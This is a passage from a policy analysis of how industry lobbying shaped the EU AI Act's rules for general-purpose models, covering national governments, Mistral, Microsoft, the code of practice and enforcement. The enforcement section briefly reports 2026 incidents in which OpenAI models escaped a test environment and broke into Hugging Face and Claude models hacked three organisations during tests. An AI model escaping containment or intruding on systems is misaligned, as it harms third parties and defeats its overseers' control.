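France and Germany continued to press for lighter duties after the December deal, but ambassadors from the member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* describes how the last holdouts came to support it. The Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party in Germany's governing coalition, dropped their objections, and Volker Wissing, the digital minister, announced on 30 January that Germany would vote in favour. France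 followed after obtaining a commitment to update the compute threshold regularly. It also secured a reference to business secrecy in a recital on copyright, which future delegated acts must take into account.

France won only small concessions, although its finance ministry said that "the French position has become favourable because we have been heard." A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. Regular updates could move the threshold in either direction, though France presumably expected it to rise as computing became cheaper. A source told Agence Europe that there were few last-minute changes and that the definition of models with systemic risk stayed the same. With Germany supporting the Act, France had little chance of blocking it and an obvious reason to present the concessions as a success.

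### Whose policy it was

Governments had the votes, but they may have used them on behalf of companies. If France and Germany were simply passing on the demands of Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, the government explanation becomes a version of the argument that industry captured the process, with companies exerting their influence through national ministries. The evidence for this is stronger than any evidence from counts of lobbying meetings in Brussels.

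Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees when it began lobbying at the highest level, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months later. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. In 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which executives from about 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The letter's other initiators were the chair of Airbus and a partner in a technology investment fund.

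Cédric O's change of position looks damning because it followed a change of employer, but the Act had changed as well. The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so O could have supported strict regulation of AI in 2022 and still disliked Article 28b a year later. His access to the government is harder to explain away. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government, and French senators criticised his conflict of interest. The government nonetheless appointed him to its committee on generative AI in September 2023, which let him give it his views without requesting a meeting. The committee also included Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

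Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust, dined with President Macron and Mistral's representatives at the Élysée Palace. He afterwards wrote on Twitter that he had never before made a point and then watched France's top leadership act on it publicly a week later. Few people who lobby governments say so in public, and the remark is good evidence that Macron listened to start-ups. But Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify which announcement Polu meant, and it could have been about funding or computing power instead of the AI Act.

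In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economics minister Robert Habeck and Wissing. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August, where he met the whole government. In lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models. Wissing similarly told Reuters in November that Germany needed to regulate "the applications and not the technology" to play in the "top AI league".

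Germany's position closely matched Aleph Alpha's, but the argument for regulating uses of AI was older than the company's lobbying. The Commission had built its 2021 proposal around those uses. Later that year, Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, drafted an article under which a general-purpose system would face duties only once someone sold or used it for an application covered by the Act. Microsoft made the same case to the Commission in March 2023. German officials could have found the idea in any of these places, and Aleph Alpha may have told them something they already believed.

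Governments also had their own reasons to oppose the rules. In April 2023, two months before the count of Aleph Alpha's meetings begins, an internal memo in Germany's economics ministry recommended "making the BMWK visible" (the ministry's German initials) in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. The memo shows officials looking for a role in AI for political reasons, though it doesn't mention what the ministry wanted from the Act. The FDP, a pro-business party, wanted lighter regulation generally, so a German digital minister from that party would probably have been sceptical of Article 28b regardless of who had lobbied him.

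Company lobbying does not explain Italy's position well. Italy signed the non-paper, but Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian developer with access like Mistral's. Ministers from France, Germany and Italy had met in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI, with technology companies present. Italy may have signed to further that cooperation, or because it agreed with the non-paper.

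However, France and Germany had not always opposed duties on general-purpose AI. Kohn and van Neerven recount that France, when it chaired the Council in 2022, added obligations for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. A presidency is supposed to broker agreement among all governments, so its drafts are an imperfect guide to national policy. Even so, France's position changed between then and November 2023. ChatGPT, Parliament's stricter text and Mistral are all possible reasons.

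France and Germany's opposition to tiers is also odd as industrial policy. A government that only wanted to help local start-ups catch up with OpenAI might have welcomed heavier duties for the upper tier, which would have fallen mainly on American companies. But the two governments opposed the tiers along with the other proposed rules. This makes more sense if they expected their own companies to reach the upper tier soon, as Mistral hoped to do and had a strong incentive to tell them. It would also make sense if they thought that regulating models at all was a mistake.

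Without Mistral and Aleph Alpha, France and Germany would have had much less to protect and might have accepted the Spanish draft. But they might have opposed it even if the companies had never lobbied, because a minister who wants a national champion can work out unaided that strict rules may hurt it. To show that lobbying had influence in the sense used here, we would need to know what officials in Paris and Berlin planned to do before the companies spoke to them, and what they changed afterwards. The meetings and lobby papers show only that the companies had the opportunity to influence the governments, and that their views ended up close together.

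### Why small companies might succeed where large ones had not

The most systematic attempt to separate these explanations is Wang's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*. Wang asks why legislators resisted heavy lobbying by American companies until June 2023, then gave way after two small European companies joined in. Wang used process tracing, a method of reconstructing events in detail to identify their causes, to follow the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang then checked three possible explanations against drafts, company position papers, lobbying records and press reports.

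All the companies warned that strict rules would harm European competitiveness, and all combined private meetings with public pressure. There was therefore no support for the explanation that the small companies made different arguments or used different tactics. The companies also made similar threats. OpenAI's Sam Altman had talked of leaving Europe, and in October 2023 Cédric O told the news site Sifted that the Act could kill Mistral.

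Wang found more support for the idea that the European companies had exclusive access to their home governments. The American companies left few records of direct lobbying in Paris or Berlin. One of the few is of a June 2023 lunch on AI to which Google invited French legislators and senior officials.

The remaining explanation is that officials found the European companies more credible. Wang concludes that this probably helped, although Mistral and Aleph Alpha supplied no more technical information than Google or OpenAI did. They were credible because they were European and competed with the American companies, so governments could treat their interests as Europe's. According to a Commission briefing for a meeting with Mistral, 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 percent from China. Officials who read those figures would have regarded a French developer as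 part of the solution to that imbalance.

This account is plausible and explains why lobbying budgets are such a poor guide to results. But the finding on access is weaker than it appears. Governments did not have to disclose such lobbying, so a lack of records does not show a lack of contact. Meta sent its table of amendments to national governments during these same negotiations, so American companies were not shut out, though they may have had less access than Mistral had in Paris.

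The comparison also has a timing problem. American companies lobbied mainly in Parliament before June, while European companies lobbied mainly national governments afterwards. Parliament and the Council have different priorities, so the second campaign might have gone better whoever ran it. The American companies also did not clearly fail. Wang notes that in October Microsoft had recommended a computing threshold to separate advanced models from the rest, and the final Act contains one.

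Wang acknowledges that the available documents are incomplete and that the evidence on credibility is indirect, and suggests interviewing EU officials next. Only those officials could say whether Mistral persuaded them or gave them a good example for a case they were already making.

Both founders were content with the final Act. Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis called it "fine", adding that a lot of work had "led to significant improvements on the finish line". Campaigners quote these remarks as proof that the companies won. The remarks do show that the companies could live with the text and that Andrulis thought the late changes had helped. They also suggest that the earlier warnings were exaggerated. O had said the law could kill Mistral, but Mensch found the final version manageable even though it kept most of the structure of the November draft.

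Mensch was no longer satisfied by July 2025, when he and 43 other chief executives asked the Commission to delay the Act for two years (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Germany may have resisted the rules to protect Aleph Alpha as a domestic rival to OpenAI, but less than two years later the company had stopped developing the most advanced models and turned to business software. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that the company planned to sign only the code's transparency and copyright chapters.

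### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after the member states approved the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, which would convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round. Microsoft would also give Mistral access to its supercomputers and offer Mistral's models to customers of its cloud service, Azure.

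Microsoft's deal with Mistral angered members of Parliament who had spent months hearing that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, said the story about European champions seemed "to have been a front" for lobbying by American technology companies, according to RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*. Green members asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral in this way. The anger extended beyond the left. Zenner, whose employer had opposed some of Parliament's stricter ideas, said Mistral had warned negotiators that it would be forced to work with companies like Microsoft if it did not get its way. "Now they got all their wishes, and they do it anyway," he told Euronews, in an interview reposted on Climateer Investing's *FrenchTech* (2024).

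Benifei drew almost the opposite lesson. He said the deal showed that Parliament had been right not to weaken the safety rules for models with systemic risk, despite "legitimate but strong lobbying" by companies like Mistral. As a negotiator, he had an interest in saying so, but the adopted text fits his account better than Zenner's claim that Mistral got everything.

Suspicion grew in June, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the investment talks had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Some overlap is likely, because France was still seeking changes in January. It is less clear whether the talks had begun by the November deadlock. Two months of work would put the start in late December, after the political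 deal, while four would put it in October.

Competition authorities examined Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, but to answer a different question. The European Commission included it in a wider review of agreements between large technology companies and AI developers, according to TNW's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to ‘decisive influence’* (2024). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided on 17 May that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation (CMA, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry*, 2024). Microsoft would own less than 1 percent of Mistral, and its other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on it, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the decision, *Twenty-Fourth Platypus Post*.

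That finding makes it unlikely that Microsoft controlled Mistral after the deal. It doesn't settle what happened in 2023, because two companies can coordinate their lobbying without either owning a share in the other. But no evidence has emerged that Microsoft directed or paid for Mistral's campaign. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose Article 28b, since it wanted to build large models quickly and release them cheaply. Its arguments were similar to Microsoft's, as one would expect from two companies facing the same duties.

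A French finance ministry official told Reuters that the government was "not aware of this partnership project" during the negotiations (*France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*, The Star, 2024). The same official called it "great news" that a young French company had joined OpenAI on Microsoft's platform. That is a strange reaction from a government that had resisted the rules for the sake of European independence, unless it mainly wanted a French company to succeed.

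## The case that developers lost the fights that mattered

In 2023 Microsoft, Aleph Alpha and eventually the French, German and Italian governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone, but the Act regulates the models. This is the main reason to think developers lost. It is stronger evidence than most comparisons between a demand and a law because the demand was close to a yes-or-no question. Either a company has legal duties because it develops a model, or it has none until somebody uses the model for a purpose the law covers.

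Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a company that only developed a model and sold access to it would have had no duties for the model itself. Such a company now has duties backed by fines, and the concessions that developers won in 2023 only lightened those duties.

Whether that counts as a defeat depends on what the Act is compared with. Campaigners who say industry won usually compare it with Article 28b, Parliament's stricter text of June 2023. Compared with the 2021 proposal, the Act looks like a heavy loss for developers. Neither comparison shows what legislators would have adopted without lobbying. Some rules for models were likely once ChatGPT had become famous, so comparing the Act with the 2021 proposal may exaggerate how much developers lost. But a law without binding model rules was still possible in November 2023, when the three governments wanted one.

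### Verdicts on the December 2023 deal

Negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours of the final trilogue. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead, but "the European Parliament's approach seems to have prevailed", Agence Europe reported. The codes would remain only as an aid to compliance. According to the same article, the Council had the upper hand in the second part of the talks, on prohibited practices and security, where governments obtained numerous exemptions. This split is consistent with the suspected trade between model rules and police powers but does not prove it.

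Agence Europe judged the deal before its text was final, but its account has held up fairly well. Most of the duties it listed for the most capable models are in Article 55. Its verdict is right on the principle that the law should bind model developers, but it gives Parliament too much credit on the details, because Parliament had wanted risk duties for every provider.

In *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, Hendrix (2023) asked the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who had covered the negotiations for Euractiv, whether industry had shaped the final language. Bertuzzi said that the model rules had been the biggest concern for large technology companies, and that their opposition tended to backfire because they had "such a reputation in Brussels" that lobbying against something united most politicians against them. Parliament had also developed the idea of regulating models as well as uses, helped by discussions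 with researchers at Stanford University who wanted to address problems at their source.

Bertuzzi had followed the Act since 2021 and had sources in the negotiations, so his impression deserves some weight, although he named no politician whose vote had changed. He made an exception for Mistral, calling its direct access to President Macron "the most powerful lobbying you can have" and saying it could still derail the law. On his account, the large American companies were too unpopular to stop the rules for models, and Mistral, a small French company with government backing, came close but also failed.

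The negotiators praised their own work. Brando Benifei, who negotiated for Parliament, credited its "resilience". Laura Caroli, whom IAPP describes as the lead technical negotiator on Benifei's staff, later gave a less triumphant account. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes the Act as "the outcome of a compromise", reached through "continuous dialogue with companies" to resolve their problems. Caroli was arguing against a delay at the time and so had a reason to stress that companies had already been heard. Even so, a negotiator on the side that supposedly won was describing a process in which companies got a good deal of attention.

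CCIA, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, said the Act's "stringent obligations" would slow innovation and drive European AI companies abroad (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded by several of the same companies, said lawmakers should have "hit pause on any legislation" until they understood AI better.

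These complaints are weak evidence of defeat. Officials had not finished the text, so lobbyists had good reason to sound alarmed. They were also objecting to the whole Act, including its rules for high-risk uses, and CCIA welcomed one of the changes to those rules. Consumer and digital rights groups were unhappy too. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the deal would leave products such as virtual assistants "basically unregulated". Specific demands that were refused, such as keeping models out of the law, are better evidence than the tone of the complaints.

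### The request for a pause

Companies tried again in the summer of 2025, shortly before the duties for models were due to begin. On 30 June, 33 European start-up founders and investors wrote that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". They meant the code of practice, which was almost two months late. On 3 July the chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Caroli and Uuk count 46 signatories, while SiliconANGLE counted 44.

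The complaint about the code was reasonable, because the delay left providers little time to study it. Caroli and Uuk reply that the code is optional and that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55, which companies had known since mid-2024. They also attribute part of the delay to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. If they are right, one group of companies helped create the uncertainty that another group then cited as a reason to postpone the law.

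The Commission kept the date, and the duties for model providers began in August 2025. The 2026 amendment did postpone the duties for high-risk uses, which gave the chief executives much of what they had requested for those uses, but it left the dates for model providers unchanged.

Losing this fight hurt developers less than it might appear. The Act already ruled out fines for the first year, and models on the market before August 2025 have a separate transition period, as Wilson Sonsini notes. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Mätzler saw that supervision from the providers' side, as a partner in a firm that represents them.

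Some of the companies do not seem to have thought their survival depended on the date. Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed the chief executives' letter three months after saying publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem, according to Caroli and Uuk. Mistral signed the code within a month of the letter.

### Who signed the code

The day after the code appeared, Meta, Google and OpenAI said they were still studying it. Stieffatre, in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*, quotes CCIA's complaint that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and leaves signatories worse off than companies that don't sign. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and Adobe, was milder and welcomed the better protection of trade secrets.

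By 1 August, 26 companies had signed, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon and Google, both members of CCIA. Companies had practical reasons to sign, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

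The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 28 companies besides xAI as signatories in April 2026, but 21 by September. Eight small organisations, such as Accexible and Lawise, were no longer listed, and one company, AI Studio Delta, had been added. All the large developers that had signed were still there, so the drop doesn't suggest that the industry was abandoning the code.

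| Developer | Code of practice | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | The Commission is assessing their answers about security incidents |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha | Signed | They can use the code to show compliance |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | It must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means |
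| Meta | Refused | It must show compliance with all its duties by other means |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not on the list | The same applies to any models they place on the EU market |

The list does not show which chapters each company signed, except for xAI, and Aleph Alpha had planned to leave out the safety chapter.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes clear that Meta's refusal did not free it from the law. Meta is also too significant a developer to dismiss. In October 2026 it announced Muse Wonder, a model it says matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

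The signatures can support either side. Companies that had fought rules for models agreed to follow a detailed code about them, which looks like accepting defeat. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety and transparency work matches the code. But companies would also sign a code that required little of them, especially if signing reduced their risk of a large fine.

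### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect a model from theft by people or another AI. She said it had also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

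Two incidents that summer made the questions urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Euronext reported that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, and an official said at the time that a more formal follow-up might be necessary.

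That follow-up came in the autumn. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had provided voluntarily insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the reports of these later questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

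The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that the Commission could do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

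These cases are the best evidence yet that the fight over regulating models mattered. In both incidents, the models were still in their developers' hands, not being used by a customer to mark exams or approve loans. A law that covered only uses would have given the Commission little basis for asking how OpenAI and Anthropic contained them. Developers now have to answer such questions from a regulator that can fine them.

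The Act may have a similar gap, however. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment, and some lawyers think it doesn't. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, developers will have much more freedom before release than the wording of Article 55 suggests.

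### The reply from the capture side

People who think industry captured the process can accept almost all of this. Companies often start by asking for more than they expect to get, so a company that asks for no rules and gets light ones may still have won on most of the details.

Caroli and Uuk provide some of the best evidence for this reply, although they were defending the rules. They write that the drafters had "substantially weakened" the code by July 2025. Model providers had their own workshops with the drafters on whether the measures were feasible, while civil society groups had no equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledged that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. If so, the leading companies had to change fairly little. A legal duty still matters, because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive,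 but the developers' defeat was much smaller than the fines suggest.

The bargaining argument is weaker for the central demand, keeping models out of the law, because developers could have won it. Three large governments adopted that position, and the dispute nearly stopped the whole Act from passing. Developers still failed to get a law with no binding duties for models. They may have won much of the detail afterwards, but the earlier result was still a defeat.

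Critics also point out that a duty on paper can change little in practice. In August 2026, a year after the duties began, many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data or none, according to Euractiv. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

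The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report violations. It is too early to judge whether that is enough. The Commission normally asks for information before it takes stronger measures, and a company that ignores one request receives another before it risks a penalty, so four months without a fine is not evidence of leniency. Weak enforcement would not by itself show that lobbyists had succeeded, since the AI Office could fall short because it has too few technical staff.

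## Duties for all models or only for the most capable

Developers failed to keep models out of the law, but they could still have got most of what they wanted in the details. Article 28b of Parliament's version gave every provider of a foundation model the same core duties. In the adopted Act, Article 53 binds all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55 adds duties only for models with systemic risk. Google and Microsoft had both asked in the autumn of 2023 for rules limited to the most capable models, so this split looks at first like a success for them.

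### What became of Parliament's duties

Under Parliament's position of June 2023, the duties applied whether a company sold its model separately, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The comparison below leaves out copyright, training summaries and energy use, which companies contested separately.

| Duty | Article 28b | Adopted Act | Result |
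|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Covers foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | Article 55, for systemic risks | Systemic-risk models only |
| Independent experts | Named as a way to assess risks and evaluate models | No duty for providers to use them | Disappeared |
| Data governance | Only datasets whose sources and possible biases the provider has examined | Providers describe their data | Disappeared |
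| Documentation | Extensive documentation and clear instructions for downstream companies | Article 53, with minimum contents in annexes | All models, with an exemption for some open-source ones |
| Registration | Entry in an EU database | Providers notify the Commission of systemic-risk models, and it publishes a list | Disappeared |
| Model evaluation | Evaluation and extensive testing during design and development | Article 55, including adversarial testing | Systemic-risk models only |
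| Incident reporting | None | Article 55 | New, for systemic-risk models only |
| Cybersecurity | An appropriate level throughout the model's life | Article 55, for the model and its infrastructure | Systemic-risk models only |
| Quality management | A system to ensure and document compliance | None | Disappeared |

Of these eight duties that Parliament wanted, the Act kept one for all models and three only for models with systemic risk. It dropped the other four and added incident reporting, which Article 28b did not contain.

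The loss of a general duty to assess risks probably matters most. Gstrein and colleagues report that, according to the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner, Parliament aimed to cover the whole chain from model to product. Providers would check for problems such as biased language early in development, whatever their customers later did with the model. It made sense to bind every provider, because small models can be biased too. Article 55 instead deals with dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a less capable model treats job applicants unfairly, the company that sells the recruitment software now has to deal with the problem.

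The Act still requires providers to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, but it leaves out the data governance duties in Article 28b. Under that article, providers would also have had to examine whether the sources were suitable and exclude data that had not gone through such checks. A provider can satisfy the Act's documentation duty by accurately describing a poor dataset.

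According to a proposal of 1 December 2023 from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), Parliament's registration rules would have required each database entry to cover the model's size, the computing power used in training, its benchmark results, its capabilities and limitations, and the foreseeable risks. Providers now give much of this information to downstream companies, or to the AI Office on request. The public sees only the training summary and whatever else providers choose to publish.

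Parliament had also wanted models to reach "appropriate levels" of predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) and corrigibility (how readily people can correct it). Article 55 omits this requirement, which would have been very hard to enforce because developers could not explain in detail how their own models arrived at an answer. The adopted duty to carry out adversarial testing is narrower, but officials can check whether a provider has done it.

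The loss of the provision on independent experts is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Article 28b told providers to use appropriate methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts, so a provider could have argued that some other method was appropriate. Under the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to help when it evaluates a model itself, following procedures in the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), in force since 10 August 2026. Parliament, by contrast, had envisaged outside experts taking part while the company was still building the model. The code of practice later returned to external evaluation.

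### What Google and Microsoft asked for

In early September 2023, Google told national governments that the Act should focus "only on the most capable foundation models", and only when they were used for high-risk purposes. The quotation comes from lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Negotiators partly accepted the limit to the most capable models, since the duty to assess risks in Article 55 covers only the upper tier. They rejected the limit to high-risk uses, so Article 55 applies however customers use the model.

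Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" and complained that the Council's text would class many general-purpose systems as high-risk. But it also asked for changes to Parliament's approach, including removing references to independent experts and exempting foundation models not placed on the market. The adopted text is close to both requests. Article 55 does not mention independent experts, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes research and prototyping before release. However, Article 28b already required providers to comply before they put a model on the market or into service, so the exemption may have changed less than Microsoft's request implies.

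On 13 October Microsoft went further and asked for rules that covered only the most capable category of models, both those on the market and those "anticipated". The request may seem surprising, because Microsoft was likely to be covered itself. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top category then under discussion, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft may have decided that rules for the largest models were coming anyway and tried to spare its smaller ones.

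Microsoft got about half of what it wanted. It had asked for models below the top category to have no duties under these rules. Those models are exempt from the duties on risk, evaluation and cybersecurity, but Article 53 imposes several others.

A few days later Google urged negotiators to reject the top tier, without any success. It compared the plan to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of running crash tests. Google's September paper had singled out the most capable models, but the two positions are consistent if Google mainly wanted the law to regulate uses. The paper had proposed using capability to further narrow a law about high-risk uses, whereas the top tier would impose duties on a model because of its capability, before anyone had used it.

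### Where the two tiers came from

Parliament took the first step away from treating all such models alike when it dropped the idea of classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Its June text gave foundation models their own duties, with a few more for generative models, which produce text, images or other content. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, objected that this was "much less broad" than Parliament's earlier work. But the duties depended on the type of model, so a small foundation model had the same core duties as the largest.

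By October, Parliament's negotiators were looking for a way to narrow the group of models covered. The day before the trilogue of 24 October, Dragoș Tudorache said in an interview that the term "foundation model" had come to include smaller models, and that negotiators were "hard at work" on technical criteria for which models the law should cover (Fleming-Jones, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He saw no scenario in which the provisions disappeared, and he expected any definition to include ChatGPT.

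Spain, which negotiated for the governments, had already written a detailed plan. It is in an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to national ambassadors dated 17 October. The table compares this plan with a later Spanish draft, which the Council circulated on 28 November, and with the final law. The table again leaves out copyright.

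| Text | Main duties for all models | Extra duties for the top tier | What puts a model in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Documentation, evaluation, risk mitigation, data governance, cybersecurity, registration | No such tier | Not applicable |
| Spanish plan, 17 October | Documentation, evaluation, letting downstream companies test the model | Risk mitigation, vetted outside testers, checks by independent auditors | Capabilities beyond the state of the art, with training computation as a stand-in |
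| Spanish draft, 28 November | Documentation, evaluation | Risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | 10^26 operations, 10,000 business users in the EU, or an official decision |
| Adopted Act | Documentation | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |

The dates make it unlikely that Microsoft invented the tier. Spain consulted the other governments on its proposals between 4 and 12 October, and Microsoft's paper is dated the 13th. By then officials from 27 countries could have heard about the plan, which supports the campaigners' suspicion that somebody told Microsoft but also suggests that the company was reacting to an idea negotiators already had. Google's September paper predates the consultation and might have encouraged officials to sort models by capability, but it used capability to argue for fewer rules.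 Spain argued for more rules and gave a reason that Google had not, which was that very capable models might have abilities nobody yet understood and might endanger lives, public health or democracy.

The lawyer Innocenzo Genna thinks the Commission probably borrowed the tiers from the Digital Services Act, which puts stricter duties on the largest online platforms (Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*). The October plan supports this guess, because it would have put extra duties on general-purpose AI systems with 45 million registered end users, the same number at which a platform counts as very large under the Digital Services Act. The plan also modelled its vetted testers on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under that law. EU officials could therefore have come up with the tiers without a lobbyist suggesting them.

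Parliament's acceptance of tiers on 24 October was less final than Kohn and van Neerven suggest. According to a Council of the European Union note dated 24 November, negotiators explored possible solutions for foundation models but reached no agreement. Both accounts can be true, since Parliament could accept the principle of tiers while the duties in each tier remained open.

Researchers supported the compromise but did not start it. The Stanford centre proposed two tiers six weeks after the Spanish plan, and wrote that it was choosing them "in line with Spain". It presented the proposal as common ground between the negotiators, not as its own idea of good regulation. Leaving aside lawyers' time, it judged that most of the lower tier's disclosures would cost developers very little, because they already had the information for their own purposes.

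The adopted law requires less than Stanford's compromise in both tiers. Stanford would have required every commercial provider to publish a report on its model and register it. Its upper tier added data governance, safeguards against illegal content and access for outside auditors, none of which Article 55 requires. Stanford also wanted to define that tier by a model's effect on society, measured, for example, by the number of its users or of products built on it, whereas the Act starts with how much computation the developer used.

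### When the outside checks disappeared

The requirements for vetted testers and independent auditors were dropped from the top tier between 17 October and 28 November, the same weeks in which France, Germany and Italy came out against the proposed rules. In the November note, Spain told the governments that its compromise took into account their "most recent feedback" and contained "only very limited obligations". The timing and the note suggest that national governments were the immediate cause, but they don't show whether those governments were repeating a request from Microsoft or the American government, or raising an objection of their own.

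Negotiators had also considered a compromise text, described in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*. It provided for adversarial tests by "internal or qualified external red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a company's own staff could have done the work. Groups outside industry wanted much more. *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from RCG, an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, asked for independent auditors to lead the evaluations of frontier models, the most advanced ones.

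The final text on independent experts is almost exactly what Microsoft asked for, but the sequence of drafts is consistent with several explanations for the match.

Between the November draft and the adopted Act, the general duty to evaluate models also moved to the upper tier, which helped smaller developers. The threshold for that tier fell from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which brought more models into it. Parliament may have accepted lighter duties for ordinary models in return for a wider definition of powerful ones. Nobody has published a record of such a bargain, but the lower threshold went against the interests of the largest companies.

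### How many models the upper tier covers

Spain's October plan suggested setting the threshold at the computation expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025. The upper tier would then have applied mostly to models that did not yet exist. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would probably have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 operations, though it could still have qualified through its number of business users. The adopted Act has no automatic trigger based on users, but its computation threshold is lower, and GPT-4 exceeded it.

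By June 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had crossed the 10^25 threshold. In 2024 some commentators had said that GPT-4 was the only one. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, because most developers do not publish how much computation they use, and some may be too high. The number of models has almost certainly grown since June 2025, as developers have released many more large ones.

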